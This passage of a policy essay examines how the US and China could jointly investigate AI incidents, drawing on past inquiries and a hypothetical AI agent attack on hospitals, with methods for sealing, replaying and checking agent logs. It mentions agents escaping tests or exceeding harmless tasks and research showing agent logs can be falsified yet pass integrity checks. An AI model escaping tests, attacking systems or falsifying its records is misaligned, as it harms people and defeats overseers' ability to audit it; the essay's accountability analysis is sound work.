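The US and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for annual meetings, working groups and special meetings at which officers discuss safety at sea and in the air above it. It does not set up a body to investigate accidents.

Its first years were discouraging. In May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The United States investigated the bombing itself and sent an envoy to Beijing with its findings. It said that its intelligence officers had chosen the wrong building, partly because of outdated maps. China rejected the explanation and suspended military contacts, though it later accepted compensation. Washington might well have offered a similar explanation for an attack on the Chinese ship,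 blaming a chatbot instead of outdated maps.

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 spy plane and a Chinese J-8 fighter collided about 110 kilometres from Hainan, an island in southern China. The fighter pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. China said the spy plane had veered into the fighter. The United States said the spy plane had been flying straight on autopilot and Wang had come too close.

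China had the EP-3 and a second fighter pilot who had witnessed the collision. A joint inquiry could have compared his account and the American crew's with the damage to the plane. But the EP-3 was also full of secret listening equipment, so the US government cared more about getting it back than having it studied. China kept the plane until July and returned it disassembled.

According to Elmgren and Koh, China did not answer American calls on the hotline between the capitals, just as it had not after the embassy bombing. The crew went home after the US ambassador signed a letter saying that his country was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing. The letter did not accept blame for the collision, but it included plans for a meeting to discuss the causes. At that meeting, the two delegations largely repeated their governments' accounts. In September, officers met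 on Guam for a special meeting under the maritime agreement to discuss how to avoid another collision. The two countries never issued a joint finding on the original collision.

China later stopped the maritime meetings for political reasons too, in 2010 over American arms sales to Taiwan and in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. The second break lasted until April 2024. Elmgren and Koh write that China also left the Defense Telephone Link, a separate military line, unused during Pelosi's visit and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Even when relations are good, a call on that line requires 48 hours' notice.

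Godek and Elmgren draw a more hopeful lesson: dialogues survive if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. The maritime agreement has survived every quarrel so far. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. But the two governments have tended to stop talking during crises. Naval officers can resume discussing navigation rules after a 20-month gap, but after that long, reviewers of an AI incident might find that the company had deleted the logs and retired the model.

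Having civilians run the AI channel might protect it a little, but a case like the Chinese ship would probably still go to the military, because Godek and Elmgren leave such matters to the defence channels. The two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but like the older channels, it would depend on somebody answering.

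### Other designs for a joint review

Several other designs would give reviewers more independence or more access. The table compares them with the channel and the IAPS dialogue. Parts of the last two columns are inferences from how each design would work.

| Design | Who would investigate | Access | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The channel agreed in September 2026 | Nobody | Only what the sender includes in a warning | Either government, by staying silent |
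| IAPS standing dialogue | Officials and experts from both countries, in a joint review | What each side chooses to bring | Either government |
| Voluntary, confidential reports | A joint working group | The reports, and any answers to its questions | Whoever holds the information; either government |
| International agency modelled on the nuclear one | The agency's own inspectors | Whatever rights its members grant | The agency's board; the inspected state, by refusing entry or leaving |
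| Plans prepared before a crisis | Whoever the plan names | Whatever the governments agreed in advance | Either government, unless the plan is binding |
| 2025 draft treaty | The United States and China separately, alongside a shared technical body | National intelligence, plus the access the treaty grants | Neither can stop the other's analysis, but either could refuse access |

Confidential reports would suit faults that both countries want to fix. A company could describe how its agent escaped from a test, and the working group could look for the same weakness elsewhere. Confidential reports would help much less in a dispute, where the injured side needs to know who was involved.

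OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, able to inspect systems and require audits. Such an agency could keep trained inspectors on staff, and its board could vote on access, so an accused state would not have a formal veto. But that state could still keep the inspectors out, as North Korea did with the IAEA. AI models would also be harder to locate than nuclear material, since people can copy a model to another country in minutes.

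Chatham House, a London think tank, has proposed that governments prepare plans before a crisis. Agreeing early helps because neither side yet knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. A plan could settle whom to call and which records to preserve. Officials would still have to follow it during the crisis, and the unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 show that this may not happen.

The draft treaty of 2025 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The treaty would limit the scale of AI training, so its inspectors would mainly check compliance with those limits rather than investigate accidents. Its way of handling distrust could still apply to incidents. The United States and China would each verify the facts for themselves and also share a technical body.

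Parallel verification requires less of either government than a joint panel does, because neither would have to accept a conclusion that the other's experts had helped to write, as the international team had to in Wuhan. But the governments could publish opposite findings, as already happens with cyberattacks. The shared body could reduce this risk by giving both teams the same original data. The teams would then have to explain any disagreement by pointing to the evidence, and outside experts could judge who was right.

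### Why each government distrusts the other

China has reason to wonder whether the talks are really about safety. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Analysts told CNA that the curbs would test the US–China détente. Asked that day about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups (China News Service).

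According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, and predicted that it would tighten its controls further. The November chip rule fits that prediction. An official in Beijing might also worry that a detailed incident report would reveal to Washington which chips a Chinese laboratory had used and where it got them.

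American officials worry about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended the practice in July as a standard technique. The dispute affects what evidence can be shared, because an American model's logs contain its outputs. A transcript of one incident would be of little use for training, but a company could reasonably object to sharing months of an agent's activity.

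Bessent has also complained that Chinese models anyone can download are "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones and have no guardrails. If somebody used such a model in an attack, its Chinese developer might have no logs to give investigators, even if Beijing wanted to help. Elmgren and Koh mention another American concern, that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel equally at risk.

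There are some signs of this. Bessent told Axios that Beijing had become more worried after Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. This is an American official's view of Chinese thinking, but Xi himself has warned about losing control of technology. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh.

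### Governments outside the channel

The channel includes only the United States and China, although incidents involving their models can happen anywhere. Elmgren and Koh defend the two-country limit because the two countries lead in advanced AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. But the channel would not have helped Australia learn of the Medicare breach any sooner. Other countries might still benefit indirectly. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the notification system sets a precedent that others may follow.

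Other governments' actions suggest they want a part in AI governance. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue open to every member. Neither has the job of investigating incidents. According to Asia Times, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, by July 2026. The nine countries that signed the supply-chain agreement chose to work with the United States. These ties might make it hard for some of the countries to be accepted as neutral in a dispute between the two powers.

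China says it wants more countries to have a voice, and Yuyuan Tantian included this in its list for the November talks. Trump told other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China risks little by taking this position while the United States is the one refusing. China itself resisted when the World Health Organization wanted to audit laboratories in Wuhan.

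## How a joint investigation of an AI incident could work

The table compares sixteen inquiries into earlier disputes. "Untested" means outside states had little reason to take a position, or no important new evidence has appeared.

| Inquiry | Access and evidence | Who investigated | Could it name a culprit? | Accused state accepted it? | Outside states relied on it? | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
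| Dogger Bank, 1905 | Witnesses from both sides; Russia kept its ships' logs | Five admirals, one from each side | Yes | Yes | Untested | Held up |
| Tubantia, 1922 | Torpedo fragments; only a copy of the submarine's log | Officers from both sides and neutral states | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested |
| Red Crusader, 1962 | Witnesses from both sides | Three neutrals | Yes | Partly | Untested | Untested |
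| Flight 007, 1983 | Radar and radio records, no flight recorders | ICAO staff | No | No | Partly | One hypothesis confirmed |
| Flight 007, 1993 | Flight recorders and Soviet tapes | ICAO team, with four states observing | No | The facts, but not all the conclusions | Released without endorsement | Untested |
| Sverdlovsk, 1994 | Families, graves, autopsies, wind records | Independent scientists | Yes | Officials disagreed | Untested | A former official agreed |
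| North Korea, 1993 | Samples; two sites refused | IAEA inspectors | Yes, a breach | No | Yes | Never resolved |
| Iraq, 2003 | Any site; poor Iraqi records | UN employees | Yes, a breach | Partly | Split | Observations held up, estimates did not |
| Cheonan, 2010 | The wreck, but no North Korean base | South Korea and four partners | Yes | No | Split | One strand weakened |
| MH17 safety inquiry, 2015 | Recorders and fragments; late access to the site | Dutch board, with Russia taking part | No | No | Yes | Held up |
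| MH17 criminal inquiry, 2014–22 | The same, plus phone intercepts | Five states, without Russia | Yes | No | Yes | Held up in court |
| Syria, UN-OPCW panel, 2016–17 | Samples and flight records; no visit to Khan Shaykhun | Three people, none from a permanent Security Council member | Yes | No | Split | Not contradicted |
| Syria, OPCW team, 2020–26 | Files, witnesses, samples | OPCW staff | Yes | Not under Assad | Yes | Not contradicted |
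| Salisbury, 2018 | Blood and site samples | OPCW experts and outside laboratories | No | No | Yes | Not contradicted |
| COVID-19, 2021 | Mostly Chinese summaries | 17 Chinese and 17 international members | Not asked to | Yes | Many objected | Laboratory rating did not hold |
| QTFY hacking, 2026 | American network records | US agencies | Yes | No | Untested | Untested |

### Rules and the wish to settle

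Accused states seem to have accepted or rejected findings mostly according to what they wanted. Britain and Russia had stepped back from war before the admirals met, Yeltsin's government could blame its predecessor for flight 007, and China welcomed a report that suited it. The MH17 safety inquiry had better rules than any of these. Russia took part, commented on the draft and could read the published replies, but it still rejected the result.

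The rules made more difference to whether a finding lasted than to whether anyone confessed. Investigators were mostly right when they examined the material themselves, as with the MH17 fragments. They did worse when they relied on what a government told them, as in Wuhan, or calculated what might be missing, as in Iraq. States that design a procedure for AI incidents can reasonably hope for an accurate finding, but they can't expect a confession, even with good rules.

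Even this is hard to separate from the wish to settle, because a government that wants to end a dispute also opens its files. ICAO got the flight recorders only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and a new government was in power.

These sixteen inquiries were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how often joint investigations work. They leave out disputes that states settled quietly and disputes that nobody investigated jointly, such as the 2001 collision near Hainan. The cases also aren't independent, since Russia or the Soviet Union was the accused state in seven of them. A few cases can still refute a sweeping claim. The MH17 investigation shows that a fair procedure does not guarantee acceptance, and the Dogger Bank inquiry shows that a body can assign blame and still have its report accepted.

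### An invented attack on hospitals

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the networks of eleven hospitals in state B and disables the systems that hold patients' records and drug doses. Two patients die. Technicians find the agent's commands and some of its written plans on a hospital server. The plans include the name of a model made by a company in state A, and somebody had rented the computers used in the attack in that company's name. A's government says thieves must have stolen the model. A week later, it adds that B may have forged the files.

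Either answer could be right. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that someone could deliberately cause AI incidents to stop governments from relaxing an agreement. Investigators in the hospital case would have at least four explanations to test.

| Explanation | What the company's records should contain | What other people's records should show | Test of the company's model |
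|---|---|---|---|
| Someone at the company or in A's government ordered the attack on the company's systems | Instructions to attack, unless somebody removed them | Traffic from the company's systems | Match |
| The agent went beyond a harmless task | An ordinary instruction, followed by the attack | Traffic from the company's systems | Match |
| Thieves ran a stolen copy | No such session, but perhaps signs of the theft | Traffic from other machines | Match |
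| Somebody in B forged the files | No such session | No matching traffic | Probably no match, unless the forger used the same model |

### Notice and the first day

B would first warn A through an existing channel, if the two have one. The notice should list the time of the attack, the systems affected, the network addresses involved and the records B wants the company to keep. B would be wise not to accuse anyone yet, because it needs A's help within hours.

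According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), such a list should cover the agent's instructions, logs and written reasoning, the exact version of the model and the software around it, the settings, and the state of any tools the agent used. The written reasoning is useful but can mislead, because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Companies may not keep these records for long. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. OpenAI emailed Australia about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened, so a company with a 30-day limit could have deleted the logs of a similar incident before the victim knew to ask for them.

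B also has to preserve its own evidence. The hospital server is the main evidence against A, and A's claim of forgery will be hard to refute if B's technicians spend a week working on the only copy.

### Sealing the logs and the model

Both sides can protect their files with a cryptographic hash, a string of typically 64 characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

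On the first day, the company could calculate hashes of its logs, model weights and account records, and send only the hashes to both governments and to a court in a third state. Months later, an investigator with permission to open a file could calculate its hash again, and a match would show that nobody had changed the file since the first day. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents, with sensitive records kept private and only their hashes shared. It warns that if the operator alone keeps the log, the log may reveal tampering, but people would still have to trust the operator.

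Companies would need to send hashes of their logs to an outside body routinely, perhaps every hour, before any dispute arises. Anyone who wanted to hide an attack would then have to falsify the log almost as it was being written. If the first hash were made only when an investigation began, it couldn't reveal changes made the night before.

The record of what an AI agent did can pass an integrity check and still be false, as Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay*. They studied the software that runs an agent and also writes this record. In 14 runs they made the software leave out the model's reply, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never produced. The software also linked the entries in a chain by including in each one a hash of the entry before. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the false entries after the software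 wrote them.

Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues ran a widely used coding agent as released, and in 19 of 28 runs it saved a record that looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had made. Careful reading often missed deliberate alterations. The AI readers with the fewest false alarms noticed about half of them, and groups of three people noticed 37 per cent.

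A second record, written by something the first writer does not control, worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the messages between the agent's software and the model from outside, then compared the two records. In one set of runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tests used small programming tasks in a laboratory, and a company that controlled both logs could falsify both. In the hospital case, the second record would have to come from a cloud provider, an internet company, the hospitals, or perhaps an independent evaluator working inside the company.

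### How much a clean log should change minds

Suppose the company hands over its log for the night of the attack, and the log contains no trace of the attack. How much this should reassure B depends on how often a guilty party could produce such a log.

Suppose there are 200 disputes like this one, and the accused state is guilty in 100 of them, meaning that somebody there used the company's own systems for the attack. Errors and odd coincidences make the log look suspicious in ten of the 100 innocent cases, so it looks clean in the other 90. If a guilty state can edit the log, suppose it looks clean in 60 of the 100 guilty cases. Investigators would then see 150 clean logs, 60 of them from guilty states. A clean log would therefore lower the probability of guilt only from 50 per cent to 40 per cent (60 out of 150).

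If sealing and an outside record cut the guilty state's clean logs from 60 to 5, investigators would see 95 clean logs, of which 5, or about 5 per cent, would be the guilty state's.

| Probability of guilt | Before seeing the log | After a clean editable log | After a clean sealed log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody with no prior view | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| A suspicious official in B | 80% | 73% | 18% |
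| A loyal official in A | 20% | 14% | 1% |

The last two rows matter most for a dispute between rivals. The two officials start 60 percentage points apart. The editable log narrows that gap to 58 points and the sealed log narrows it to 17. An innocent state therefore has a strong reason to want its companies' logs sealed in advance, because otherwise it has no good way to clear itself.

All these percentages are invented, and the most doubtful is the assumption that a guilty state would produce a clean sealed log in only 5 cases out of 100. If it could falsify the log while the software was writing it, and so produced a clean one in 30 cases out of 100, the probability of guilt after a clean sealed log would be 25 per cent. The calculation also doesn't cover an agent that A's government ran on a private copy of the model, because that run would never appear in the company's log.

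### Agreeing on the mandate

Once the records are sealed, the two governments could take a few weeks to agree on a mandate. They should settle the questions and the tests before anyone opens a file, because afterwards each side would know which ones favoured it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how to turn a vague statement into one that investigators can check. The claim must specify the rule in question, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and how to reach a verdict from those records. "The company had nothing to do with the attack" doesn't meet these requirements, but "No agent on the company's service connected to the eleven hospitals between 1 and 14 March" comes much closer. The mandate could name the company's logs and the hospitals' network records as the evidence.

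The commission could find such a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. One authenticated connection to a hospital would contradict the company's claim. Supporting it would be much harder, because investigators would need records that would have revealed any connection, including one the company had left out of its log. If those records are missing, the commission should find the claim undecidable and report which record would have settled it.

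The mandate should also settle how the commission treats missing logs. Zhao treats a missing log as a failure of record-keeping, separate from the verdict. This is sensible for logs deleted on schedule before B gave notice. For logs that disappear after notice, the two states could agree in advance that the commission may draw an unfavourable conclusion.

A would probably resist a question about state responsibility at this stage. B could leave that question out, as long as the commission is allowed to say who ran the agent and on whose instructions.

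### Choosing the members and laboratories

A panel of five could work, with one member from each state and three from elsewhere. Three votes would decide, so neither state could block a finding. The states should draw up a list of acceptable members before any incident. Anyone who has worked for the company or advised the hospitals could testify but shouldn't vote.

Two laboratories in different countries should do the technical work, running the same tests on identical copies of the sealed logs. The organisers could mix in transcripts from other AI models without telling the laboratories which ones they are. If a laboratory wrongly attributes one of these transcripts to the company's model, the commission has reason to trust its other results less. The organisers should announce this check in advance, because Russia caused a lot of trouble over an unexplained control sample in the Salisbury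 case.

Experts from A and B should watch the tests, as the four states did when French technicians read the Korean airliner's tapes. The commission should give weight to either state's own experiments only if the other state had a chance to observe them.

### Examining the model without giving it away

The company will want investigators to test its model without being able to take it away.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a mutually trusted data centre, which all parties believe is secure enough not to leak what they examine there. One technical aid is a protected area inside a chip that runs only programs both sides have approved and hides the data from both. The paper cautions that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and adds that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

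The setup for one investigation could be fairly simple. The two governments choose a building in a third state and fill it with ordinary computers that have no connection to the outside. Engineers from both sides may take the computers apart and inspect them. The company brings the weights on a drive, and each side calculates the hash with its own program. If both results match the hash from the first day, the model is the one the company sealed. Guards from both sides watch the room until the company's staff have erased the weights.

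Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point to a useful precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, and could even supply its own aircraft. This shows that rivals can sometimes agree on which instrument to use even when they can't agree on any results it might produce.

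Managed access would then limit what investigators could take out of the room. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a test could report as little as yes or no. A large model's weights can fill terabytes, so investigators could leave with several kilobytes of results, roughly a few pages of text, without being able to take more than a tiny fraction of the model. The company could read those pages first, but the final report should list anything the company removed.

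The company might have sealed the wrong model on the first day. To check, investigators could ask customers in B for answers they had saved from the company's service that week. The sealed model should be able to reproduce those answers too, and the company does not control the customers' copies.

### Replaying the recorded session

The main test is a replay. Investigators give the sealed model the recorded instructions and everything the agent read during the attack, including the responses from the hospitals' computers. They check whether the model would have written what the log contains. Because the responses are stored, nobody has to connect to a hospital again.

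Investigators who rerun a language model can't expect the same text every time. The model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software picks one, normally with some randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that researchers who turned the randomness off and sent a large open model the same request 1,000 times still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

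A model can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a busy server, the order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together. When two tokens have almost equal scores, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

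When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to run in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test, a batch of answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) instead proposes generating text in the ordinary way and then checking it in a fixed order. But the hospital attack probably took place on a server without such measures. Baker and colleagues explain that, with some models, an exact replay may require all the requests that the server handled together, which in this case could include other customers' private conversations.

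*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) offers a more practical method that allows for small differences. The software makes its random choices from a starting number called a seed, which the log must include. Investigators feed the recorded text to the model and calculate, at each position, which token it would have picked with that seed. They always continue from the recorded text, so an early difference does not affect the results at later positions.

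In tests on three open models, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method could also tell a model from a heavily compressed version of itself within 300 tokens. Investigators need the correct settings and a set of honest runs to learn how much variation is normal. When Karvonen and colleagues combined results from different types of chip, the smallest changes to one of the models became hard to detect.

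If the replay doesn't match the log, somebody may have edited the log, used another model or recorded the wrong settings. A match doesn't prove the log is true, because the company has the model and could write a harmless instruction, let the model respond to it and save the result as the record of that night. This false log would replay perfectly, and only hashes deposited at the time or records held by others could expose it.

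### From the model to the operator

A successful replay of the files from the hospital server would make it very likely that the company's model carried out the attack. It would weaken A's claim of forgery, unless B had access to the model too. But thieves with an exact copy would produce the same match, so the test would provide almost no evidence about who started the agent.

If the police seized the machines used in the attack and found a copy of the weights, investigators could compare its hash with those of the company's models. A match would mean an exact copy. If the thieves had trained the model further, the hash would be different, and investigators would have to compare the weights themselves. According to *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of such methods, this requires full access to both models. The comparison is also typically weak if somebody has merged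 several models or trained a new one on the original's outputs.

Sometimes investigators can only identify the model on a suspicious server by sending it questions and studying the answers. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 115 known models, asking each 20 questions four times. The method named the right model 81 per cent of the time by picking the closest match, and 90 per cent of the time with a trained classifier. In the test, the correct model was always among the 115. In a real incident, if the attackers used a model that wasn't on the list, the closest match would point to an innocent developer. Even an error rate of one in ten is much too high to support an accusation between states, though the result could still give investigators a lead.

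Investigators have to identify the operator in more traditional ways, such as asking who paid for the machines, where the traffic came from, and which employees could copy the weights. An account in the company's name isn't enough to identify the operator. In one of Zhao's examples, an email was sent from an agent's account, but the agent's log has no matching entry. The agent might have sent it outside its normal path, the log might have lost the entry, or a person might have used the same account.

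Interviews could help, especially with people who had no part in the decision. Baker and colleagues suggest that a company send many employees on routine visits to an office run by the investigators. If all the visits are the same length, the company can't tell which employee reported something. The method fails if only a few loyal people knew.

### Comments, dissents and the report

Both states should receive the draft and have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to comment. The commission would publish the comments with its replies, as the Dutch Safety Board did, and correct any mistakes. The text should not need either state's approval. The report should give a level of confidence and a vote for each finding, and anyone who disagrees with a finding should be able to explain why beside it. For the hospitals, the result might look like this.

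| Finding | Confidence | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent disabled the systems at eleven hospitals | Very high | 5–0 |
| It used a version of the company's model that the company had withdrawn in January | High | 5–0 |
| It ran on rented machines in a third state, outside the company's service | Moderate | 4–1 |
| How the copy left the company | Undecidable; the January access logs no longer exist | 5–0 |
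| Who gave the agent its task | Undecidable | 5–0 |

B's member dissents from the third finding, arguing that a company employee could have controlled the rented machines remotely. The other members reply that they found no sign of such a connection, but that the third state gave them only part of its network records.

Many people in B would be disappointed that nobody is held responsible for two deaths. But the report makes it implausible for A to say that B forged the files, and B can no longer treat the model's name as proof that A's government attacked it. Both governments also know which records to ask for next, and the company has to explain why it lost control of its weights.

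### Objections to such an investigation

The objection about trade secrets is the easiest to answer. The secure building would let investigators test a model without taking it, and the company could check what they took out of the building. The remaining risk is that a capable intelligence service might tamper with a computer in a way the other side's engineers would miss. A company may accept that risk after an incident that kills two people, but not after every minor breach.

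Companies can solve the problem of deleted logs only in advance, by keeping them. Once a log is gone, investigators can't recover it from its hash and have to rely on whatever other people recorded. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running a large model, so privacy is a better reason than expense for deleting logs, since the stored conversations may include medical records. Companies could keep logs longer for agents that can reach outside networks and delete ordinary chats sooner.

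Few neutral experts are available because most people who know how to run frontier models work for a few companies, largely American and Chinese. Specialists who could inspect the secure building's computers are also scarce. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, including graduate students, and another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. States could partly address the shortage by training a standing group of experts from other countries, as the OPCW does with its laboratories. Until they do, having experts from both sides watch the same test is probably more realistic than finding people with no ties to either.

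Speed is a harder problem, because the whole procedure would take months and B's government might face demands for retaliation within days. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets deadlines in hours and days, in the hope that states will wait for a ruling before they act. That may be enough time to answer a request for clarification, but two laboratories could hardly finish a replay so quickly. Sealing the evidence within a day and investigating slowly would be more realistic. In the meantime, the two governments could agree on temporary steps that would not count as admissions. For example, the company might suspend the suspected model while B holds off on sanctions. None of this would restrain a government that had already decided to retaliate.

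There is no good way yet to jointly investigate incidents involving military systems. The secure building could protect a military model's weights as well as a company's, but investigators would also need the agent's orders and the intelligence it had read. As with the Chinese ship, managed access could not hide these. A military could at least deposit hashes of its logs with a third state without revealing the contents. If a later government opened the files, historians could then check that nobody had altered them, an assurance investigators lacked with the Korean airliner's tapes.

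Openly released models are the most difficult case. If anyone can download the weights, even a perfect replay would narrow the suspects only to those with enough computing power to run the model. Investigators would have to rely on payments, network records, seized machines and informants, as in an ordinary cyberattack. Sealing a company's logs in advance would not help them.
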